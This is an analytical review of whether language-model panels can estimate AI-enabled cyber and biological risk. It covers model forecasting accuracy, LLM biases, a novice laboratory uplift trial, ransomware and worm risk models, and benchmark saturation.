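The evidence that models answer alike is stronger. Two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. Models from different companies agreed almost as often (69.2%). Some of the gap between models and economists arises because nearly all the models' answers fell into three categories. If everyone had answered at random in the proportions in the table, two models would have agreed 44% of the time and two economists 28%, which would account for about half of the gap. But this concentration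 doesn't inflate the correlation between two respondents' answers, which was 0.65 for models and 0.37 for economists.

Models that usually vote the same way can still give very different estimates of an effect's size, as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 did for the number of ransomware gangs.

### Forecasts that can be checked

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' forecasts of the American economy every quarter since 1968, so they can be compared with what happened. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini play the survey's participants, using details such as their education, job and employer. The model also received the economic data available at the time and the median forecasts from the previous survey. It forecast the same variables as the participants, up to four quarters ahead, for surveys from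 1999 to 2023.

The models' median forecasts were similar to the human ones and often closer to the outcome, especially at longer horizons. Most of this accuracy depended on the previous human medians in the prompt. Removing them reduced accuracy drastically, while removing the personal details increased the errors only slightly. Risk panels usually have no earlier human estimates to include in the prompt.

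The previous median also contains any errors the human forecasters shared. Hansen and colleagues write it as the best possible forecast plus the average human bias, so a model that follows it picks up both. Comparing the direction of the model's errors with and without the median in the prompt would help show where a shared bias comes from. A bias that appeared only when the model saw the median would come from the prompt, while one that was also there without the median was more likely learned in training. The main accuracy measure, the average size of the error, can't distinguish these cases because it ignores direction.

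The training data may also have included some of the outcomes, since they run to October 2023. When the team prompted the model for past values, its errors were 16 times as large as in its forecasts for the current quarter, so it probably hadn't memorised the figures. But text about the deep recession that followed the survey of late 2008 could still have influenced its forecasts. The team also tested forecasts for 2024, which avoid this problem but cover only one year.

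Language models have quickly gained on skilled human forecasters in predicting public events. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found them well behind the experts. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

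The best systems are therefore now about as good as the best human forecasters, but the evidence that they are better is thin. The superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from 2024, and newer systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new round of human forecasts.

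ForecastBench also gives participants a strong hint. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the forecasters, including the humans, see a recent market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what the price is worth on the benchmark's index, where answering 50% to everything earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
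|---|---|
| Institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system | 76.6 |

The test models did little better than guessing until they saw the price, and even then they did worse than they would have by copying it. They are closer to SaferAI's simulated experts than the winning systems are, because the winning systems search for news and combine several models.

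### Questions that never resolve

A forecasting question resolves when its outcome becomes known. Firms improve their systems by rerunning them on old data from resolved questions and checking which instructions would have worked better. Nobody can do this for the effect of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

The questions also differ in form. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark has only yes/no questions and none that require estimating a quantity, such as the number of attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute did not plan to add questions about ranges until autumn 2026.

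Risk estimates are also conditional, since they assume an AI of a stated capability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The systems have probably improved since then, but the institute's researchers still thought them worse than superforecasters on conditional questions.

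Even an accurate conditional forecast may understate the uplift that attackers get from their own AI. In a future where gangs have an AI that can solve every Cybench task, the firms they attack may have one too. A forecaster who takes this into account might correctly expect little change in the gangs' success, because the firms' AI could offset the uplift from the gangs' AI.

Underestimating AI progress may be the best example of an error that models share with people. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have done so every year. It lists as one of their misses a forecast from summer 2026, which gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. These misses aren't independent, because AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a long list of them may amount to one large surprise.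 They are also about when AI will reach a capability, while SaferAI's questions are about an AI that already has it. A forecaster could expect capabilities too late and still judge correctly how much a given AI would help criminals.

Assigning a model a different outlook doesn't seem to fix the problem. The institute's researchers said that a model told to expect fast AI progress just raises its answers to all AI-related questions, without working out what such progress would imply. A model told to play a worried specialist on a risk panel might do the same.

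### Biases of the models' own

Malcolm Murray, first author of SaferAI's malware pilot, argued in a May 2026 essay that language models may have biases of their own, which need separate study. If so, organisers can't assume that precautions designed for people will work on a panel of models, or that a panel free of familiar human biases is reliable.

Tests with known answers give him some support. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models problems that people often get wrong. Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only an 8.3% chance of having it. People often neglect how rare the condition is and answer much too high, but the models' direct answers were close to correct.

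People tend to overstate in hindsight how predictable an event was, but some models shifted their estimates in the opposite direction. Jhang told models the outcome of an everyday situation, then asked them to ignore it and estimate its probability from the situation alone. Three current models, one of them at two settings, gave the outcome a lower probability on average than when they hadn't been told it, so a check designed only to catch the human error would have missed the effect.

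The evidence on anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen, is mixed. To measure it, researchers show a high number to one group and a low number to another, then divide the gap between the groups' estimates by the gap between the numbers. The resulting index is 0 if the numbers had no effect and 1 if the estimates moved as far as the numbers did. People score about 0.49. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that one model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 0 on facts it had learned and 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities. The high scores don't necessarily show bias, because following the number may be reasonable when it's the only clue.

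Jhang ruled out that explanation by telling the models that the number came from an unrelated random generator. The questions were about real facts, and the small model Qwen3-8B still scored 0.95, while gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20, so a method that reduces the bias in one model can increase it in another.

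Warning a model about earlier scores may not help either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded work on a numerical task after seeing such scores. Telling the model to beware of them increased their effect by 6.7%, and asking it to reason step by step increased the effect by 47.7%. The paper recommends leaving out irrelevant scores, but organisers of a risk panel can't leave out the baseline because the experts need it.

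Models seem to share people's overconfidence and exaggerate it. In *Had Enough of Experts* (2024), Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues asked models for probability distributions of December weather in 25 cities. Many were so narrow and wrong that they were less useful than a single day's observation. Epstein and colleagues found that newer models still give ranges that miss the truth too often. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared models with people. People who were only 50% sure of their answers were right 54% of the time, while the models became more overconfident as they became less sure, which is a weakness when estimating unprecedented risks.

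None of these experiments used risk questions, where a model may have no known fact or simple formula to rely on. Organisers could test for anchoring on risk questions by adding an irrelevant figure to the briefing sheet, such as the number of gangs in an unrelated crime, and changing it between runs. They could also give the same sheets to human specialists to see whether any effect occurs only in models.

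## Biology: expert forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

In biology, unlike in the ransomware studies, researchers have measured a quantity that experts had estimated beforehand. In 2025, 153 beginners attempted laboratory work with or without language models, and 77 people forecast how many would succeed. Searches turned up no study in which language models estimated biological risk factors from benchmark scores, so the biology evidence concerns human forecasting, the standard against which researchers would judge a panel of language models.

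### No machine panel and no record of attacks

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) comes closest to a machine estimate. Kim and Potluri split a language model's instructions into steps, and for each step a program finds the 20 benchmark questions with the most similar wording. They use the results on those questions as the step's chance of success, then multiply these chances to get the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. No simulated expert considers whether a beginner could do the work, and Kim and Potluri acknowledge that they treat correct information as sufficient for success.

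Two people with doctoral-level training rated the same instructions. In one case the program estimated a 0.8% chance of success and the raters estimated 0.5%. In the other, the program estimated 1.2% and the raters 16.5%. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. A fourteenfold gap in one of two cases is poor support for the method, though Kim and Potluri take the results as indirect support.

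Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to apply SaferAI's method to biology and concluded that there was too little evidence to produce a number. In cybersecurity, a modeller can correct a wrong baseline against breach reports. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how many happen in a year, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can make their estimates more carefully, but they have no outcomes to test them against. Anterola and colleagues also found no published study that both estimates every step of a biological attack against an explicit baseline and has the acceptance of several AI companies. A European consortium is working on the problem, and SaferAI leads its risk modelling.

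### A written test and a yearly risk

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

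One assumption concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of written questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in virology experiments. The questions target tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge people usually acquire in a laboratory rather than from textbooks. Epoch AI therefore considers the test much more informative about real risk than two other common biology benchmarks (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anterola and colleagues report that experts score about 22% on it and leading models about 52%. But because the test is written, a high score doesn't show that an AI could guide a beginner through the same experiment.

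The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The experts had to assume that AI would reach this level in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study.

These two answers limit how likely the experts can have thought the assumption was. If p is the chance that AI reaches the level in time and r is the risk if it doesn't, then

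0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Even if r were zero, p could be no more than 20%. Medians from a group don't have to be consistent with each other, as one person's answers do, but the result agrees with the participants' forecasts about timing. Most of them didn't expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested it.

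The fivefold rise is therefore hard to interpret. An expert who expects a capability after 2030 but is asked to suppose it exists in early 2026 has to imagine AI progressing much faster than expected. Other dangerous capabilities would probably exist by then too, and part of the extra risk may come from those. The question measures the risk experts associate with the test result, which can be more than the risk they think the capability itself would cause.

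Another survey answer supports the same conclusion. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, slightly lower than the estimate for a high score on a written test. The difference may be due to chance, but one would expect a demonstrated ability to do the dangerous work to imply much more risk than a test score. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

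### What beginners achieved in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical side directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. These models included o3, which had matched the virologists.

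Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory. They had no protocol and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The task-by-task figures come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial:

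| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Five people succeeded at all three core tasks without language models and four succeeded with them, so two more successes would have put the group with language models ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success rates this low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It could therefore easily have missed a modest effect, though its result is good evidence against a very large one.

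A statistical model that combined all five tasks after the trial estimates that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These analyses suggest that language models help somewhat, though the range includes no help at all.

The table also shows why risk models need conditional probabilities. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the language model group, which would suggest that language models raised success by two thirds. The actual rates of completing all three were several times higher and showed no gain from language models. Success at one task made success at the next more likely, partly because capable participants tended to succeed at several tasks and partly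 because participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus. Even perfect estimates for each task would have given a badly wrong total if they did not assume success at the earlier tasks.

### Why a high test score didn't help more

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on the virology test and similar benchmarks. One explanation for the gap is that experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, for instance, the models often gave incorrect sequences. Participants with language models first requested materials sooner than the others but asked for the right ones about equally often.

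Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image for analysis, although all had received four hours of training. But heavier users were no more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

The trial may understate the help available from current AI, because the models are more than a year old and users have since become more practised. Participants also had only eight weeks and could not study at home. But the organisers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and never requiring anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case for frontier AI.

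Evidence on newer models is limited. Anterola and colleagues collect results from Anthropic's trials, in which people write plans rather than do laboratory work. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the differences between these models may not be real. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another planning trial, which compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gives beginners material help, but it reports an outlier and a small sample, which would make a real effect easy to miss.

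### What forecasters had expected

Before the laboratory results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts. The table adds the rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when they planned the trial, and the last column divides the second figure by the first:

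| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

At a 27% success rate, about 21 of the 77 people with language models would have succeeded, but only four did. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. It also can't plausibly explain why the gain fell short of the predicted 15 percentage points, since a standard calculation from the counts puts the largest plausible gain at about seven points.

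The forecasters' medians imply that language models would make success 2.3 times as likely, and the trial's 95% range for that ratio is 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed, but the trial doesn't quite rule out the proportional uplift they expected, which is the part of the forecast that a risk model would use.

Which group forecast best also depends on the measure. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, and Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more here than knowledge of the field. Yet the virologists' ratio of 1.3 was closest to the result and nearly the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' later statistical model gives for the core tasks. The virologists seem to have overestimated beginners' general ability more than the effect of AI. With only 17 virologists, this could easily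 be luck, and the differences between the groups' forecasts were not statistically significant.

The same 77 people estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median was 0.3%. The institute first heard about the trial in August 2025, so it surveyed them after o3 had met the condition that the earlier experts had linked to a risk of 1.5%. The panels differed, the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, and some participants may not have known about o3's score. Still, if the 1.5% had been a good guide to how experts would react, the later estimate would probably have been higher. People may respond quite differently to a hypothetical benchmark score than to one an AI has actually reached.

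### Agreement with experts is not accuracy

Experts predicted that AI would reach high test scores years later than it did, and then expected AI with such scores to help beginners more than it detectably did. A panel of language models that reproduced the first survey would have forecast the virology result for after 2030, and one that reproduced the second would have predicted a 27% success rate. Both panels would have passed a test of agreement with human experts while repeating the experts' errors. This is a realistic possibility, given the general evidence that language models can repeat human bias.

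The two errors can partly cancel in a forecast for a particular year, because one puts the danger too late and the other exaggerates it. SaferAI's questions take the capability as given, so only the second error affects them, and it makes the estimates too high.

In the ransomware comparison, the simulated experts gave lower estimates than the humans did. Lower forecasts of success were more accurate in the laboratory trial, so an estimate below the human average isn't evidence of an error. But the trial doesn't show that the simulated experts were right about ransomware, because beginners in a laboratory have to learn to work with their hands, whereas an AI can write and run code itself.

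Agreement among the human experts is no better a guide. The estimates of 65 forecasters moved much closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's answers. They expected 7% of participants with language models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. Even if the true chance of success were exactly 7%, the success rate in a group of 77 people would typically differ from it by about three percentage points through luck. The forecasters also expected the rate to rise only slowly, to 11% by 2030, although a similar expectation about test scores had just proved wrong.

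### Scoring people and machines on the same trial

A trial like this provides the true success rates, which researchers need to tell whether a machine panel makes the same errors as a human panel. They could give both panels the same description of the participants, tasks and AI systems, and ask them to forecast the success rate in each group. They should finalize the prompts and forecasts before anyone sees the results.

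Part of this test is possible now. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the models that Lorenz and Fritz used, finished training before Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, so without web access they could answer the same questions as the 77 forecasters. But whoever ran the test would know the outcome and could adjust the prompt until the panel did well. A new trial would avoid this problem. Active Site intends to repeat its study, and Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

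The scoring should cover ranges as well as best guesses, because machine panels are known to give ranges that are too narrow. Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters on 12 questions with a rule that rewards forecasts for being both accurate and informative. Under one common rule of this kind, each forecaster names a value that the success rate has a 90% chance of staying below. The penalty is 0.1 times the distance between that value and the result if the result is lower, and 0.9 times the distance if it is higher, so a point of overconfidence is penalised nine times as heavily as a point of excess caution. With a result of 5.2%, a forecaster who named 40% gets a penalty of 3.48, one who named 12% gets 0.68 and one who named 4% gets 1.08.

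A simulated panel also has to beat simple rules. One is to use the forecasters' 12% for the internet group and assume that language models add nothing. This would have missed the result for the group with language models by seven percentage points, while the median forecaster missed it by 22. Simulated experts that only repeated this baseline would therefore have looked very accurate in this trial. Individual tasks are better for exposing such repetition, because the apparent help from language models varied between them. A panel that understood the work might have predicted a clear gain in growing cells and none in assembling DNA. But the same people attempted all the tasks, so 12 questions about this one trial provide much less evidence than 12 separate trials would.

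A good score would support a panel's estimates of practical skill, which is only one part of a biological risk model. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) assumes that a trial finds AI enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI can also help plan an attack. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work put the rise at 0.1% to 0.6%. Even assuming the trial result, Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. A laboratory trial cannot measure many of the remaining unknowns, such as how many capable people would attempt an attack.

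## Whether benchmark scores are the right thing to ask about

SaferAI asks human and simulated experts to estimate what attackers could do, given the hardest benchmark task the attackers' AI can solve. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, objected to this approach in a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong. He thinks it would be better for specialists who know an AI system well to estimate the yearly damage directly. Jakub Krys defended SaferAI's approach but conceded that relying on just two benchmarks is "probably the main limitation".

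### The case for a direct estimate

Roger argues that specialists who have studied a new system know much more about it than its benchmark scores show. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026 and whose scores he considers a poor guide to its potential impact. He also doubts that multiplying separate estimates adds much, so giving experts a detailed description of the AI instead of a benchmark task wouldn't satisfy him.

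SaferAI takes nuclear safety as its precedent. Roger believes modelling contributes far more there, because engineers understand a reactor from end to end, whereas cyber attacks involve opponents who adapt. Criminals may attack much more often once attacks become profitable, and firms may improve their defences once they lose enough money. Governments may intervene if the damage grows, and AI may make new kinds of attack possible. Roger calls these crucial considerations, meaning each could massively change the total. He argues that a fixed formula leaves them out, while a specialist can allow for them when estimating the total.

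This is only partly true of the ransomware model. An expert estimating the number of gangs can include newcomers attracted by better odds, but no expert can account for better defences, because SaferAI's models hold defences constant. If AI raises the gangs' chance of success from 5% to 8%, the formula multiplies the damage by 1.6. If firms then use AI to bring the chance down to 4%, the damage ends up a fifth lower than it was originally.

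Krys had said that experts reach consensus more easily on narrow questions. Roger's last premise is that this is a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The organisers themselves chose how to combine the steps, so their model hides that disagreement.

He still wants data on narrow questions, but as an input to a looser judgment. His alternative could be as simple as letting one capable group like METR, which tests AI systems, do its best without a formal procedure. He doubts that SaferAI's method is much better than that, though he says he doesn't know the field well.

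### What the separate steps are for

Krys replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. He also cited a textbook that favours breaking estimates into parts, but its evidence dates from 1988 to 1996, and he accepts that it may not apply to AI risk. He is also unsure whether the benefit remains once the separate estimates are multiplied.

His better argument is that experts who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind. They misread even narrow questions, as most of the simulated experts did with the one about the size of the ransom. That mistake would have been almost impossible to find in an estimate of total yearly damage.

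Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from. In the invented ransomware example, AI multiplied the four risk factors by 1.2, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.25, and the damage by 3.6. SaferAI divides up an increase using logarithms, because these turn multiplication into addition:

share of a factor = ln(ratio for that factor) / ln(ratio for the total)

The chance of success accounts for 37% of the increase, attempts for 32%, damage per attack for 17% and the number of attackers for 14%. SaferAI applied the same calculation to the steps of its human-estimated ransomware model. With the AI systems of late 2025, the rise in the chance of success came largely from easier access to administrator rights. At saturation, the rise was spread more evenly across the steps. A defender can use this breakdown, which a single damage figure doesn't provide, to choose what to protect.

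### How errors build up

The cost of separate estimates depends on whether their errors cancel. Suppose that each of ten risk factors is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, in either direction, and that r is the correlation between the errors. The typical error of the product is then 1.5 raised to the power √(10 + 90r):

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 3.6 |
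| 0.5 | factor of 20 |
| 1 | factor of 58 |

If experts who estimate the total directly are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.25. At lower correlations, multiplying the steps is more accurate, provided the formula is right.

A language model's errors may well be correlated. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ransom question, Claude Opus 4.1's estimates for the hardest task were above the human medians for gangs, attempts and ransoms. If the model tends to overestimate, asking directly about total damage would introduce that bias once instead of several times, but the single answer could be further off than any of the separate ones.

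### A study that asked both ways

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, used both methods on the same problem in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves) that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that in 2017 one such worm, WannaCry, caused about $1 billion of damage and another, NotPetya, about $10 billion.

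Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to assume a study result rather than a benchmark score. In this scenario, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months. An elite exploit is an attack program that needs no action by the victim, runs code remotely with high privileges, and works against software on more than 10 million systems. Halstead and Righetti chose exploit development because they consider it the main obstacle to building such a worm. Both 2017 attacks used exploits developed by the US National Security Agency and came within two months of those exploits being leaked publicly.

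Their risk model is much simpler than SaferAI's. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, the chance of an attack is the chance that the class is able to launch one multiplied by the chance that any of its members is willing. If p₁ to p₅ are the results, then

expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

If there were only two classes, with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one attack would be 28%. The model covers only the first major worm of the year, because that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators. This restriction avoids having to estimate some of Roger's crucial considerations.

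People made all the estimates. In the first round, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts took part, and they also answered direct questions. The table gives their medians for 2026; the baseline probabilities follow from the reported ratios:

| Direct question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, baseline | about 12% | 5% |
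| The same, with the assumed AI | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the assumed AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The answers about probability and damage are not very consistent. Halstead and Righetti use the baseline probabilities to calculate an expected damage of $2.4 billion for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. When asked about damage directly, the experts gave a figure six times as high and the superforecasters gave one ten times as high. The damage question covered all worms in the year, not just the first very large one, but smaller worms seem unlikely to account for the difference. Halstead and Righetti call the high baselines implausible, since past damage has averaged about $1 billion a year.

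Very small probabilities explain much of the difference. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That alone adds between $0.95 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage, while a 20% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion adds at most $0.2 billion. The direct estimate therefore depends heavily on whether people can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

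But the historical average doesn't prove them wrong, because it is based on two attacks in 17 years. A 3% yearly chance of a worm causing $150 billion of damage would add $4.5 billion to the expected annual damage, yet there would be a 60% chance of no such worm in 17 years.

The proportional increases varied less. Respondents thought the assumed AI would multiply the risk by 3 to 4.5, whichever direct question they answered. The same people gave all these answers in one survey, so the ratios aren't independent evidence, but they depend less on the disputed baseline.

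In the risk model, the extra damage came to roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The experts, the superforecasters, and Halstead and Righetti broadly agreed on this scale. Some of that agreement came from the model's design, because Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage per attack themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion. But people disagreed substantially about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are.

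This disagreement matters for policy because respondents expected safeguards on AI models to stop mainly less skilled attackers. A survey limited to the total would have missed this disagreement. That supports Krys, but there were so few respondents, with only four experts in the second round, that one or two people could have moved the medians.

### When a language model gets an ill-matched question

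The worm study could focus on a single ability because acquiring that ability is the main obstacle to the attack. Many attacks have no single main obstacle. Espionage, for example, requires a much broader set of skills, and ransomware depends partly on deceiving employees and negotiating with victims. SaferAI has only its two benchmarks to choose from, so it has to base even its estimate of the expected ransom on a hacking task. SaferAI acknowledges that a benchmark for economic harm may be inherently difficult to design.

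Human specialists sometimes object to being asked to estimate risk from benchmark scores, and an organiser can then change the questions. A language model will usually produce a number and a plausible explanation. Its explanation may include doubts about the task's relevance, as GPT-5.1's often did, but the number still goes into the calculation.

Organisers could test for this with irrelevant tasks. If a panel raises its estimate of ransom payments as much for a harder cryptography puzzle as for a task involving the victim's business data, it is probably responding to the difficulty alone. Organisers could also let simulated experts answer that a task gives no information about the step, and count how often they do.

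Replacing the steps with a direct question would not solve the problem. Roger's argument relies on specialists with first-hand knowledge of an AI system, but a simulated expert may know nothing about a new system beyond what is in the prompt. Also, if the simulated expert gives only a total, nobody can check whether it allowed for better defences or new kinds of attack.

Language models make it much cheaper to try both methods. Krys says SaferAI would like to use direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones but has lacked the time and money to pay specialists. Its human study of one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. A panel of language models could answer the direct question and all the separate ones within minutes. A large gap between the results would show that the estimates were inconsistent, but not which one was wrong.

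### What happens when the benchmark runs out

In October 2025, Murray and colleagues set the level of current AI at 22 of Cybench's 40 tasks (55%) and five of BountyBench's 40 detection tasks (12.5%). The Cybench figure is well out of date, since Claude Opus 4.6 has now scored 93%, which leaves about three tasks unsolved. SaferAI chose its benchmarks partly because existing systems had not saturated them, and Cybench hardly meets that requirement any more.

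Once an AI can solve the hardest task, the mapping gives the same estimate for every stronger AI, so it can miss large improvements. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, which Halstead and Righetti describe, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 from the same flaws. Anthropic was testing its own models, and the earlier test left out some of a browser's normal protections. Even so, Cybench had only about three unsolved tasks left to reflect the difference.

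The question also becomes vaguer at the top of the scale, where the benchmark is saturated, because experts no longer have a harder task that they know the AI mostly fails. One expert may picture an AI that barely solves the hardest task, while another pictures something far more capable. This could explain some of the wide disagreement at that level.

Scores on BountyBench have more room to rise than scores on Cybench, at least on the tasks SaferAI used. When Zhang and colleagues launched BountyBench in May 2025, the best systems detected only 5% of the vulnerabilities. SaferAI found that estimated ransomware damage was much more sensitive to BountyBench scores than to Cybench scores, so saturating Cybench alone has a limited effect on the total estimated damage.

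How close BountyBench is to saturation depends on how much information the AI gets. One system based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected 5% of the vulnerabilities when it had to find them itself, but exploited 67.5% when it received a description of the flaw. Zhang and colleagues can therefore delay saturation by giving less information, but experts would have to make new estimates for the harder version.

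Scores can mislead in other ways. One of the five systems, OpenAI's Codex CLI, refused 11.2% of the tasks on safety grounds, so its results may understate what attackers could do with the same model without safeguards. It exploited only 32.5% of the vulnerabilities but patched far more, and SaferAI's models don't account for how such patching helps defenders.

### Richer evidence, and what it can't replace

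Krys says SaferAI is adding other kinds of evidence. One is the cyber range, a simulated network in which an AI must carry out several steps of an attack in sequence. This would address panel B's objection in the malware pilot that solving isolated puzzles doesn't show that an AI can combine them. It could also measure the conditional probabilities in the risk model more directly, by recording how often an AI that has entered a network goes on to get administrator rights.

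Transcripts, the records of what an AI did during a test, can show whether it failed because of a small mistake or because it had no workable plan. Incident records show what real attackers achieved, so they reflect the effects of policing and better defences. A panel of language models could quickly revise its estimates as this evidence arrived, but it would still have to judge how relevant each kind was.

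The type of benchmark may matter too. Roger thinks measured capability can track real effects. He argues that if people had known in advance how long a programming task AI could complete in 2026, they would have predicted something close to today's revenue from AI coding tools. AI reached top scores on exam-style tests sooner than people expected, but without the effects they had imagined. This judgment is made in hindsight, but it suggests using benchmarks with longer tasks that are closer to an attacker's work.

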